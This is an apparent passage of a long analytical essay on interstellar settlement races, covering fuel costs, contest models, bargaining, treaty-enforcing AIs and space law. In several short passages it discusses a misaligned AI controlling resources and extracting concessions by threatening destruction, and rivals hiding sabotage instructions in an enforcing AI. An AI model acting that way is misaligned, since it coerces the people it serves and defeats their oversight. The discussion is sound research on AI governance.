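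The Eudaimonians would lose less once everyone was travelling close to light speed, where extra fuel adds very little speed. Burning more fuel could still shorten the stops between flights if it let a colony grow faster.

### Would cautious settlers lose?

Buhler's essay series *What values will control the Future?* (2023) generalized Hanson's idea into the "grabby values selection thesis". The thesis is that some values lead their holders to claim more territory than others, so the most powerful civilizations should, other things being equal, hold values that favour expansion.

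Buhler expects selection among groups within a civilization to matter much more than selection between civilizations, unless somebody locks in the civilization's values early. He considers the thesis trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect would be, partly because of Shulman's argument that settlers with almost any goal have a reason to claim territory first and use it later.

A reader thought selection for grabby values was fairly weak within our own civilization. Such selection needs many different groups competing for a long time, with the winners gaining influence as they go. The people now trying to control AGI seemed to the reader only somewhat more grabby than average.

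Buhler answered with an imagined race between "pure grabbers", who value expansion almost for its own sake, and "safe grabbers", who want it only if it is safe. An AGI helps each group in proportion to its size and doesn't fix anyone's values. If the groups compete separately, Buhler expects the pure grabbers to win. If the safe grabbers join their rivals to make the expansion safer, they slow the project down, and the others gradually push them out until only those who don't press very hard for safety remain. He added that we shouldn't expect to see this selection yet, because nobody has begun to settle space.

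The example shows how caution could disappear without anyone arguing against it. But it assumes that safety keeps slowing settlers down, which depends on what the cautious settlers do. With the 94-year generations of the earlier example, a colony that spent one extra year at every stop checking the safety of its next launch would make its lineage about 1% slower, enough to lose a great deal of territory. It could avoid most of that loss by checking during the 44-year flight, when the probe is mostly idle.

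A delay for long reflection before the first launch would be harder to make up. The settlers would still travel just as fast, but a less cautious rival from the same system could reach everything before them. Caution seems to put settlers at the greatest disadvantage at the start, which is also when a central authority would have its best chance of making everyone wait.

### How many stops the race has

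Hanson's selection effect needs many generations, and the farther each seed can fly, the fewer generations there are. With stops every 40 light-years, a lineage would pass through 2,500 generations while crossing the Milky Way, enough for small differences in how long colonies stayed at each stop to add up. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan takes only two or three generations. That would allow almost no selection for speed, so the outcome would depend mostly on who controlled the first launchers.

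Hanson and Shulman are partly arguing about different distances. Hanson assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly travel a million light-years in one voyage. That rules out a direct flight even to Andromeda, so his model fits a race within the Milky Way better than one across the universe. Shulman considered the whole reachable universe, where there are fewer places to stop on the journeys between galaxies.

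Even over many generations, the fastest settlers would take over only if others could not match them. If settlers with other aims can copy their goals accurately, wait to use what they claim, and save resources without losing much speed, Shulman is right that they could keep a large share of the frontier. If saving resources slows them by even 1% at every step, and at least one rival group wants only to spread, Hanson's selection effect would push them out. Shulman's strategy also works only if the patient settlers can keep their claims until they are ready to use them. If attackers can take developed systems with few resources, the settlers would have to keep arming after the race for empty systems had ended.

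## How much matter and energy would a settlement race use up?

Hanson and Shulman disagree partly about how much matter a group would have to use up to outrun its rivals, but neither of them calculated the amount. Settlers in no hurry would use almost none. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), a paper on the absence of visible aliens, estimates that a probe travelling at 0.01c carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. A square kilometre of solar collectors at Earth's distance from the Sun could supply that in a few hours. That implies a probe of about 10 kg, and launching the same probe at 0.999c would take about 430,000 times as much energy.

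In *Space races*, Sandberg calculates how much matter and energy a settlement race at such speeds would use up. He assumes that technology has reached its limits and that people can turn any matter completely into energy. He also assumes that nobody gains by invading a claimed system, because the owner could destroy its resources first.

### The price of speed

Suppose a group owns matter of mass R. It makes a fraction f into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them. The energy available is (1 − f)Rc², and bringing the probes to a Lorentz factor γ takes (γ − 1)fRc². Setting the two equal gives

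γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

A group that turns half its matter into probes can launch them at 0.87c, and one that turns only a tenth into probes can launch them at 0.995c. Doubling the Lorentz factor requires halving the mass of the fleet.

Probes also have to stop. An ideal rocket, with an exhaust of pure light, needs a total mass 14 times its payload's to brake from 0.99c and 45 times to brake from 0.999c. The table includes this extra mass for a trip of 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. Energies are multiples of mc², the energy that complete conversion of the mass would release.

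| Speed | Kinetic energy per kg of craft | Launch energy per kg of payload, with braking fuel | Trip time (years) | Years saved over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 5.6 | 111,111 | |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 86 | 101,010 | 10,101 |
| 0.999c | 21.4 | 955 | 100,100 | 910 |
| 0.9999c | 69.7 | 9,860 | 100,010 | 90 |

Going from 0.99c to 0.999c saves about 910 years but takes 3.5 times the kinetic energy, or 11 times the launch energy if the craft carries its own braking fuel. Only a racer would have much reason to use the extra energy.

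### What stops a craft from going faster

Real engines greatly increase the extra energy needed to go from 0.99c to 0.999c. With Sandberg's figure for a fusion rocket, a 30-gram replicator needs a launch mass of about 140,000 tonnes to stop from 0.99c and 2.2 billion tonnes to stop from 0.999c. Launching at the higher speed takes about 57,000 times as much energy.

Dust also limits how fast a craft can safely travel. Sandberg assumes that a craft breaks up if a grain hits it with more energy than all its chemical bonds contain, which is about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. By that rule, a craft must weigh at least 21 kg at 0.99c, or 73 kg at 0.999c, to survive hitting a 2.5-microgram grain. The rule is rough, since a real impact would blast a cone through part of the craft, and shielding might help. But it shows that heavier craft can safely go faster, so a racer with matter to spare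 could use it for armour.

Interstellar gas acts like a beam of radiation on a craft moving near light speed. Each cubic metre holds about 600,000 protons, and at 0.87c they deliver 46 kilowatts per square metre, about 34 times the intensity of sunlight at Earth. At 0.99c, the same formula gives more than a megawatt per square metre. A one-metre cube would reach iron's melting point at a Lorentz factor of 12, so it could never travel at 0.999c, where the factor is 22. A metre-long rod with a cross-section of one square centimetre could reach a factor of 96.

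A group can also accept losses and send spares. If a craft of cross-section σ travels a distance L through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, it hits σLρ of them on average, so the group must launch about e^(σLρ) craft to expect one survivor. That is about 20 craft if the average is three hits, and about 10 trillion if it is thirty. Sandberg describes the limit as nearly binary, with a route either safe enough for a few heavy craft or so dangerous that only swarms of the smallest possible probes have a chance.

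### Rich and poor racers

Sandberg's basic result is that when two groups from the same system, with the same technology, race for the same targets, the richer one wins. It sends probes as heavy as its rival's to the same places and uses its extra matter to make them faster.

Suppose the rich group has 60 units of matter, the poor group has 40, and each builds 10 units of probes. Their Lorentz factors are 6 and 4, so the rich group reaches every target 100,000 light-years away about 1,900 years before the poor group. The poor group might do better by giving up half its targets. With 5 units of probes, it reaches a Lorentz factor of 8 and arrives at the remaining half about 630 years before the rich group.

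If the rich group sees this before it launches, it can send 5 units of probes to the contested targets at a factor of 9 and another 5 units elsewhere at a factor of 3. That uses exactly 60 units and wins everything. It could launch 160 years after its rival and still arrive first at the contested targets. But if the rich group has to commit first, the poor group can pick the half where it will win. The result depends on what each group knows about the other's plans and on who launches last, which gives the poor group a reason to hide its plans or choose its targets at random.

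The overtaking formula also gives groups a reason to wait before launching, because over a billion light-years, travelling faster by one billionth of light speed makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg infers that rational groups might all wait until technology stops improving, and that the richest would then win anyway.

### Harvesting nearby systems first

A group that starts poor could also become rich on the way. If it first expands in all directions at speed v for t years, the matter it collects grows as t³:

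R(t) = (4π/3)ρv³t³,

where ρ is now the amount of usable matter per unit of volume. It then burns this matter to launch much faster probes at the distant target.

Sandberg gives an example with a target 200 light-years away. One group owns 80% of a solar system and launches at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The other owns 20%, so it could launch at only 0.55c and would arrive after 361 years. Instead, it first spreads through nearby space, where each cubic light-year holds 0.004 solar systems' worth of matter, and then launches a fast fleet at the target. Sandberg leaves the probes' own mass out of the total matter used, so the fleet's Lorentz factor is 1 plus the mass of the harvested matter divided by the mass of the fleet. In this example, the fleet's mass is one solar system's worth.

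| Years spent gathering | Harvest (solar systems) | Speed of the dash | Total time to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.67c | 302 years |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.86c | 239 years |
| 12 | 4.9 | 0.985c | 215 years |
| 20 | 23 | 0.999c | 220 years |
| 40 | 181 | 0.99998c | 240 years |

Sandberg puts the poorer group's best result at 214 years, 26 years ahead of its richer rival. If the poorer group spends less than seven years gathering, it is still too slow to win, and if it spends more than 40, its rival's head start is too large.

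The example leaves out the time needed to turn a newly reached system into usable energy. Sandberg mentions this delay as a possible obstacle and cites an earlier estimate of about 40 years. Adding 40 years to every row would make the poorer group lose. The strategy would then work only for targets beyond about 275 light-years, which still covers nearly all of the galaxy. It also depends on a mistake by the richer group, which, as Sandberg points out, could have sent faster probes to the same nearby systems and harvested them itself.

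### Why the fuel comes from a small region

Since harvesting first makes later probes faster, one might expect racers to consume everything they reach. Sandberg concludes that they wouldn't, because volume grows so quickly with distance. To bring N probes of mass m to a top Lorentz factor γ, a group has to harvest out to

r = [3Nm(γ − 1)/(4πρ)]^(1/3).

The radius grows only as the cube root of γ. For the fleet in the 200-light-year example, a γ of 2 requires everything within 3.9 light-years, and a speed of 0.999c requires everything within about 11. Sandberg also considers an extreme γ of 100 million, at which radiation left over from the Big Bang would hit the craft hard enough to create new particles. The radius is then only 464 times larger than for a γ of 2, or about 1,800 light-years for this fleet. A sphere of that radius contains roughly 100 million solar systems' worth of matter,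 or a tenth of one per cent of a galaxy of 100 billion stars.

At the lower speed of 0.96c, Sandberg's formula implies that the Sun's mass could send about 54,000 tonnes of probe to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. (His text gives a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) If those probes had to brake with fusion rockets, about 3 kg would arrive at each star, still a hundred times the mass of the 30-gram replicator.

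Converting matter completely into energy may be impossible. The fusion reaction that Armstrong and Sandberg use releases 0.375% of the fuel's mass, so a group that relied on it to power its launches would need about 267 times as much matter. The harvest radius would grow only 6.4 times, because it scales with the cube root of the matter needed.

A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers one launch from one region. If every colony strips its surroundings to launch the next one, as in Hanson's model, the launches could together consume much of the easily used matter along the frontier, even though the amount one region uses is trivial. Sandberg's low estimate therefore depends on flights long enough to make such stops unnecessary.

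### Probes as lottery tickets

Sandberg makes two exceptions, and in both the waste comes from the number of probes. One is a route so dusty that a group has to send a huge number of spares. With ten times more dust, the farthest galaxies would each need 700 trillion antimatter probes. If every galaxy in range needed that many, launching them all would use 4.7 billion years of a Dyson swarm's output, nearly the rest of the Sun's life. That energy is equivalent to only 0.005% of the Sun's mass. Whether this counts as ruinous depends on whether people can convert mass directly into energy or must rely on sunlight.

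The other exception begins when both sides reach the same top speed. More energy no longer gets anyone there sooner, but an extra probe might survive where a rival's fails, or arrive slightly ahead by luck. Sandberg compares such probes to lottery tickets. Each side has a reason to match the other's extra probes with more of its own, and the speed limit doesn't cap the total. Contest models can estimate where this escalation would stop. At 0.99c, burning even 1% of the Sun's mass would mean launching about 6 × 10²⁶ of Armstrong and Sandberg's 5-kilogram probes. That number would be absurd in a race for one planet, but less obviously so in a race for a galaxy that will go entirely to the winner.

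### Could probes refuel and multiply in flight?

*Relativistic Colonization*, an online essay inspired by Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, predicts far more waste. It argues that a probe would do better to collect matter on the way, copy itself, and arrive as a fleet that could settle a whole galaxy at once than to lie inert for millions of years. Even an inert probe that left 10,000 years earlier would have spread through only a small part of a galaxy 100,000 light-years across by the time the fleet settled the rest. Societies living on board could also do research and raise their speed from 0.99c to 0.999c.

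The essay calls the likely outcome "absolutely terrible". Matter in space hardly moves compared with the craft, so the travellers must accelerate whatever they keep to their own speed by throwing the rest backwards. Most of the reachable universe could end up as rocket fuel for travellers who would hardly have time to enjoy it because their clocks run so slowly.

The physics behind this fear is sound. Suppose a craft moving at speed v sweeps up gas of mass μ and adds a mass m′ to itself without slowing down. In the best case, everything else leaves as light shining backwards, with energy E. Conservation of energy requires μc² = γm′c² + E, and conservation of momentum requires γm′v = E/c. Together they give

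m′/μ = 1/[γ(1 + v/c)].

The craft can keep at most 23% of the gas at 0.9c, 7% at 0.99c and 2% at 0.999c. It keeps much less if it can't convert matter completely into energy. With Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for fusion, a craft at 0.99c would have to process about 1,600 kg of gas to add one kilogram to its mass. Most of the gas would then be left moving backwards as spent fuel instead of turning into light.

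Finding enough gas is harder. At the interstellar density that Sandberg uses, each square metre of scoop sweeps up 9.5 milligrams per light-year, or about 0.95 kg over 100,000 light-years. At 0.99c the craft could keep 67 grams of that, so it could double its mass while crossing a galaxy only if the craft and scoop together weighed less than 67 grams per square metre of scoop. The average density of ordinary matter across all of space is about three million times lower, which reduces the limit to about 0.2 grams per square metre for a journey of a billion light-years. A magnetic field might act as a scoop wide enough to meet these limits, but it would also have to handle the megawatt per square metre that the gas delivers. A craft that doesn't stop couldn't collect matter from stars or planets, since at 0.99c it would pass a star the size of the Sun in under five seconds.

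Commenters on *Relativistic Colonization* raised some of these problems. One pointed out that flying straight at 0.99c would beat flying at 0.999c through a series of waypoints. For this to hold, the detours would only have to lengthen the route by 0.9%, equivalent to steering about 8 degrees off course. The author accepted that matching speeds takes a lot of resources, but replied that craft could stop rarely enough to average more than 0.9c, and that rivals would then compete to make the fewest stops.

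Rare stops do make sense over intergalactic distances. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at 0.5c could travel 7.5 billion light-years if it stopped every billion years to regain its speed, compared with 4 billion if it only coasted. But only one probe and a few spares need relaunching at each stop, which would use very little of the matter and energy nearby.

The fleet's main advantage also disappears if the inert probes are numerous enough. A group that can send tonnes of cargo to every star in the reachable universe can settle a whole galaxy at once without collecting anything on the way. In-flight replication therefore looks like an option for racers who have run out of ways to win that use fewer resources. If it became practical, the gas between galaxies, which makes up most of the ordinary matter in the universe, would be most at risk.

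One reader took the essay to mean that humanity should avoid developing powerful space technology before a singleton exists. The author was wary of that conclusion and preferred to ask exactly what kind of coordination would prevent this particular failure. He added that coordination would be much easier if ships turned out to be slow enough for probes and colonies to exchange messages at length.

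### Matter used too early

Even settlers who used little matter and energy on the way could waste what they found by using it too soon. Sandberg warns that early use could lose a factor of 10³⁰. The figure comes from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), which suggests that advanced aliens might be aestivating, or sleeping until the universe cools, as some animals sleep through a hot season.

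Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. Computers can avoid this heat for many steps by making the steps reversible, but correcting errors eventually requires erasure. Space is now at about 3 kelvin and will cool until faint radiation caused by the expansion of the universe stops the cooling at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, in about 1.4 trillion years. One joule would then be enough to erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as today. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, if used then, could support more computation than the whole observable universe could if people used it now.

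The practical gain from waiting would be smaller, because near the final temperature it would take about 10¹⁷ years to get rid of the heat from a single erasure. The design that Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic runs at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, because below that temperature quantum effects rather than heat limit storage. That temperature is about 300 million times colder than space is today, so the gain would be closer to 300 million than 10³⁰.

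Sleeping also requires a civilization to have solved its internal coordination problems and to be able to hold its territory. Sandberg and colleagues list both as assumptions, but settlers in a race may meet neither. In an online discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a critic argued that groups that used matter immediately would outgrow those that saved it. Another participant replied that sleepers might leave unbeatable defences in every system.

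The critic also asked why sleepers would tolerate the loss of starlight but stop an impatient neighbour from using it. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that an average star loses less than 0.07% of its mass by shining over its whole life. If the sleepers can convert the remaining mass to energy later, they would lose little by leaving the stars alight or letting a neighbour collect the light. A neighbour who converted the stars themselves would be a much greater threat.

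Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. In their view, the scarce resource is negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of maximum disorder, and one bit of it erases one bit of error at any temperature. Landauer's limit seems to make a cold sky an advantage only if the sky is the only place to put the disorder.

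An ideal engine running between a block of rock at 300 kelvin and another at 100 kelvin can power bit erasures and put the resulting disorder into the colder block. If each block needs 1,000 joules to warm by one degree, their total entropy will have risen by 1,000 × ln(4/3), or about 288 joules per kelvin, by the time both reach 200 kelvin. That is enough for 3 × 10²⁵ erasures, whatever the temperature of space. The universe is full of hot and cold matter that people could use this way today without giving up anything they could have gained by waiting.

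On this account, waiting is worthwhile only after a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has evened out every difference within it. Bennett and colleagues add that even cold, uniform matter would be worth taking, because people could use it to build containers that trap some of the background radiation as another reservoir. They conclude that a cooling universe gives a civilization an extra incentive to control as much of it as possible. Their reply therefore strengthens the case for racing rather than waiting.

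The thermodynamic argument seems right within its limits, but it assumes nearly perfect, reversible engines, and Bennett and colleagues say that the finite supply of background radiation might undermine both their model and the one they criticise. They also accept that a civilization loses a possible later gain whenever it releases entropy into space while the background radiation is still warm. Racers would do this constantly, through rocket exhaust and the waste heat of industry built in a hurry. Friction also makes computers create more entropy per operation the faster they run. Despite the dispute, careful early users would have little to regret, but a group racing its neighbours would have few opportunities to be careful.

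## Could rivals agree to divide space instead of racing for it?

Rivals who burn matter to outrun each other could often do better by agreeing in advance how to divide space. The more matter a race would burn, the more an agreement would save. Economists estimate such losses with contest models, in which each side uses up resources to win a larger share of a prize.

### A contest for the next galaxy

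Imagine two powers that each own half of one galaxy and are competing for a second. Each burns part of its half to build and launch probes, and wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total effort. If A burns c_A and B burns c_B, both measured in galaxies, A ends with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A/(c_A + c_B).

A gains by burning more until the extra territory is worth no more than the matter it costs. That happens when

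c_B/(c_A + c_B)² = 1.

The powers are identical, so both burn the same amount, c. The condition reduces to 1/(4c) = 1, which gives c = 0.25. Each power burns half of what it owned, wins half of the second galaxy and ends with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy, each would have ended with the equivalent of one galaxy. The race destroys a quarter of their combined resources, but neither side can safely stop alone, because the other could then take the entire second galaxy by burning very little.

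For a prize of V galaxies, the same steps give c = V/4 as the amount each side burns, up to the 0.5 galaxies it owns. If the prize is ten galaxies, each side would like to burn 2.5, so it burns all 0.5 it has. Together they burn only one galaxy out of eleven, and each ends with 5 instead of the 5.5 it would have under an even split.

The loss also depends on whether extra effort keeps helping. The last column of the table assumes it stops helping once a side has burned a hundredth of a galaxy, perhaps because its probes are then as fast and numerous as they can usefully be.

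| Prize (galaxies) | Burned by each side (galaxies) | Share of the total lost | Share lost if effort beyond 0.01 galaxies is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.5 (everything) | 33% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.5 (everything) | 9% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.5 (everything) | 1% | 0.02% |

The proportional loss is greatest when the prize is twice as large as what the rivals already own. If the prize is much larger, they are just as reckless with their original territory, but that territory is a small part of the total.

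A race wastes more when there are more rivals. If ten powers each own a tenth of the first galaxy and compete for a second, each burns 90% of its share, and the race destroys 45% of the two galaxies' combined resources.

Settlers who advance in stages could lose matter again at each stage. If they burned everything they held to win ten times as much, and then kept doing the same with their winnings, they would burn about 10% of all the matter. If each stage only doubled their holdings, they would burn about half.

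### Where the optimists and pessimists differ

People who expect little waste argue that a group can use a tiny fraction of its resources to send an enormous number of probes at nearly top speed, so using more would gain it nothing. This is the case shown in the last column of the table. Sandberg's calculations support the claim about speed.

Pessimists reply that racers who can't go faster can still send more colony ships, escorts and warships. Like Hanson, they doubt that anyone can fly straight across the universe. If they are right, colonies in the middle will keep finding new targets within range, and rivals will compete for those too.

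Neither side has measured how quickly extra effort stops helping. The optimists seem right about speed, but the pessimists' point about numbers is harder to dismiss. Most of the extra ships are useless unless a large fleet that arrives second can drive out a small one that arrived first, in which case the contest continues after everyone has reached top speed.

### Threats that cautious groups can't copy

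An agreement that would make everyone richer may still divide the gains unfairly. Paul Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* examines a related problem involving AI whose goals differ from those of its makers. Suppose such an AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. If the humans form 99 groups, each as capable as the AI, then by symmetry they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the future. This argument works only if a human group can copy any strategy the AI might use.

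Christiano regards the assumption as a useful approximation and lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that a group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy that strategy, because it doesn't want the world destroyed and everyone knows it.

A simple game shows how a cautious power can lose in this way. Two powers want the same galaxy, and either can use a weapon that has a 60% chance of winning the galaxy and a 40% chance of destroying it. The cautious power values winning at 3, its rival's victory at 2 and destruction at 0. The reckless power also values winning at 3, but values both its rival's victory and destruction at 0. The cautious power chooses first, and can use the weapon, surrender or pass the choice to its rival. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

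The reckless power would use the weapon if it got the chance, because doing so is worth 1.8 to it (60% of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. The cautious power can foresee this, so it values passing at 1.2 (60% of 2), using the weapon first at 1.8, and surrendering at 2. It therefore surrenders. The reckless power gets the whole galaxy and nobody destroys anything, even though the cautious power had the same weapon and moved first. Another reckless power in the cautious power's place would have used the weapon.

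Christiano has no firm view on how serious such bargaining problems would be. He worries less about recklessness that causes destruction by accident, since he thinks it is much easier to cause extinction on purpose. He also points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing something terrible without doing the same thing itself. This is easiest while everyone is still in the Solar System. It would be much harder if the minority had a thousand-light-year lead or could destroy everything with a single device.

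Patience can also give a small group more than its share. If an AI with 1% of the resources devotes all of them to the far future and humans devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI contributes about 9% of the total effort. A bargain based on each side's strength in the race would then give humans less than their share of resources.

### What the parties need to know

To agree on a division, two rivals need similar views of what would happen without one. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon's work on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength.

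Suppose two powers dispute 100 star systems, and a war would ruin 20 of them. If both think the stronger power has a 60% chance of winning, it can expect 48 systems from a war and the weaker can expect 32. Any agreement that gives the stronger power between 48 and 68 is better for both. But if the stronger power puts its chances at 80% and the weaker puts its own at 50%, they expect 64 and 40 systems from a war, and no division of 100 systems can give both that many.

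A power can weaken itself by showing its strength to a rival. Assadi notes that if the United States tried to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, it might help an enemy find them. A cryptographic method called a "zero-knowledge proof" might help. It lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else, but nobody has shown how to do this for a whole military force.

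Information also goes out of date. Rivals in the Solar System can learn about each other within hours. Powers 1,000 light-years apart would have to negotiate using information about each other's strength that was 1,000 years old, and would wait 2,000 years for a reply to an offer. An agreement is therefore much easier to reach before anyone leaves.

### Choosing a division

On the largest scales, galaxies fill space fairly evenly, so two powers could each take half of the sky and get about 10 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies. This split would be less fair within the Local Group, because most of its stars are in two galaxies and whoever got Andromeda's half of the sky would get far more. The powers could divide Andromeda separately or draw lots for it. Assadi mentions weighted lotteries as a way to settle disputes over indivisible things, such as a throne. A power with a 60% chance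 of winning a war would get a 60% chance of winning the draw.

Dividing the Sun's energy is most urgent, because whoever controls it can outbuild everyone else. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an online essay on space governance, points out that one group can shade another's solar collectors by building closer to the Sun. The other group can then move even closer, until the heat becomes too great for its machines. An agreement that assigned orbits would also need a rule against blocking another group's sunlight.

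Rivals may find it easier to agree on shares before they know who will be ahead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that the United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligent AI first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of all future resources to a 20% chance of having everything, but a side that has already won no longer has that reason to share.

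This argument depends on how much people value additional wealth. Someone who already has a million galaxies may care little about another million, and would then prefer the guaranteed share. A group that wants to fill as much space as possible values every galaxy equally, so it would be indifferent between the guarantee and the gamble, and would gain from an agreement only by avoiding the waste of a race. Assadi cautions that the human tendency to value each extra bit of wealth less is part of our present psychology and could change.

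### Verification before launch

An agreement does little good if one side can break it in secret. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes how a group might begin a Dyson swarm while pretending to mine asteroids. The collectors could be millimetres thick and almost invisible when edge-on to Earth, or the group could work on the far side of the Sun. In the essay's growth model, the collecting area grows 80 times larger in four years and 150 times larger in five. If the group spent $500 million at the start, a rival that noticed after four years would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

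The essay gives only about a 20% chance that someone could hide such a project, and then only briefly. A commenter was more doubtful because the necessary industry doesn't exist, and building it quickly would take a joint effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to conceal. That objection is convincing for the next few years, but it weakens once large asteroid mines are common, since a swarm would need much of the same equipment.

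Inspectors would also have to trust their instruments. Assadi cites as a warning the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers competed to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks harmless to experts. The organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that tries to reduce nuclear dangers, and contestants had to write software for a disarmament treaty that would compare an object with a known warhead and report only whether they matched. The winning program secretly changed how much data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling fakes while keeping its real weapons.

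The trick might have failed in a programming language that lets people prove mathematically what a program does. Even then, the two sides could misunderstand what they had proved. An AI able to settle a star system would be far harder to inspect than that program.

### Treaties that travel with the probes

Even if rivals could inspect each other perfectly before launch, they would still face what Assadi calls a commitment problem. If two countries agree to a 60–40 split, the one with the larger share can use its new resources to demand more. On Earth, governments enforce contracts between businesses, but nobody reliably enforces agreements between sovereign states.

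One remedy is escrow. Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums that they would lose by breaking it. This could work for rivals in the Solar System, but a deposit only restrains people who want it back, and a colony with its own star would have little use for money on Earth.

"Treaty bots" might last longer. The idea, which Assadi credits to Bostrom and Shulman, is that rivals jointly build machines to enforce their agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could make such machines possible and that the agreements might last indefinitely. For interstellar settlement, the arrangement could work like this:

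1. The rivals agree on a map and a few rules, and jointly build an AI whose goal is to enforce them.
2. They install it in every probe that either side launches and give it control of the engine and the replicating machinery.
3. At its destination, the AI refuses to build on territory that belongs to the other side. It also puts a copy of itself in every new probe.
4. Copies on each side of a border watch for violations and share what they see.

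An agreement between rivals is harder to enforce than a constitution within one power. A single founder has to worry about building the enforcing AI badly, while rivals also have to worry that the other side has sabotaged it. A hidden instruction could make the AI ignore one side's violations millions of years later, when the other side might be unable to respond or even find out.

A treaty could also work as its makers intended and still turn out badly. They might have misunderstood dark energy and divided the universe so that one side got far less than the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that an agreement could continue even if both parties came to regret it. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a guide from a careers advice organisation, offers the partial remedy of requiring every uncrewed mission to be able to respond to messages from Earth after launch.

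The rivals could require both their signatures on any change to the treaty, so that neither could rewrite it alone. But a correction sent ten years after a probe left at 0.99c might not reach the probe until it had stopped and begun to build. One rival might also have conquered the other and taken its signing key. The safest treaty would probably be short, as with a constitution.

### World government, coordination or strong defences

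Assadi thinks agreements between rivals are one of three ways people could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they won most of the territory.

A world government could forbid whatever gave competitors an unwanted advantage, but it would have to last. Assadi notes that a government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of Earth's remaining habitable time. In space, it would also have to act before independent groups got out of reach.

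Without a world government, strong coordination among separate powers might serve the same purpose. Assadi's example is the Turkish fishing community of Alanya, which prevented overfishing in the 1970s without outside enforcement. Fishers limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered locations. They drew lots for their starting places, then moved along by one each day so that everybody got a turn at the best spots. They also monitored each other. Settlers couldn't rotate through galaxies, and they might not see a neighbour cheating until a million years after it happened.

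The third possibility is that defence has a strong advantage over attack. A group that could hold its territory with little effort would not have to copy its competitors or reach an agreement with them.

Assadi combines the three into a lower limit on the chance of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

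If each of these is 50%, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%. If they are equal, each has to be below about 21.5% to bring that minimum under 1%. Dismissing the danger therefore requires high confidence in at least one safeguard. The true chance could be higher than the minimum, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

The calculation leaves out extinction and AI takeover, and it assumes that competition would decide the future if all three safeguards were missing. Shulman's argument about patient settlers gives some reason to question that assumption, because if they could keep up in a race, the race might barely favor some settlers over others.

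### Space law today

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, which took effect in 1967, bars countries from appropriating any part of space, including the Moon, through sovereignty claims, use or occupation, or "by any other means". *Return to the Moon* (Nelson and Schuman, 2026) quotes this wording and contrasts it with a remark in August 2025 by Sean Duffy, then the acting head of NASA. He said of the part of the Moon with both ice and sunlight, "We want to get there first and claim that for America."

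Several governments distinguish between owning territory and owning what someone extracts from it. According to New Space Economy's *Who Owns the Moon's Water* (2026), six countries have laws that allow companies to extract space resources. The United States passed its law in 2015, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates, Japan, Brazil and Italy followed between 2017 and 2025. Their licensing systems and environmental standards differ.

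The Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for space exploration, had 61 signatories by January 2026, up from eight in October 2020. China and Russia have a competing lunar programme with its own rules. The biggest space powers have not joined the Moon Agreement of 1979, a stricter treaty.

Perry's *From Seabed to Space* (2026) compares space resources with deep seabed mining. In both cases, a Cold War treaty treats the resources as a common heritage, while an American law authorises private companies to pursue them. According to McGill University's *After Artemis II*, the Artemis II mission, which took a crew to the Moon and back in April 2026, avoided the treaty's unresolved questions because it did not land or extract anything.

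These questions could become much more important than who owns lunar ice. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that present law would allow someone to take control of the Solar System by building a Dyson swarm. Spacecraft already collect solar energy while orbiting the Sun, and American law allows asteroid mining. A rival could reply that taking most of the Sun's light amounts to appropriation "by means of use". But the treaty has no enforcement body, and the swarm's owner would soon have more power than everyone who objected.

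### Delaying or restricting claims

MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to agree on new rules for space before a country or company with a temporary lead can claim so many resources there that nobody could ever catch up. They fear this could happen in an "intelligence explosion", the subject of their paper, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI and technology advances very quickly. They compare such a claim with the expansion of Russia, which used better military technology to increase its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, and has kept much of it through several revolutions.

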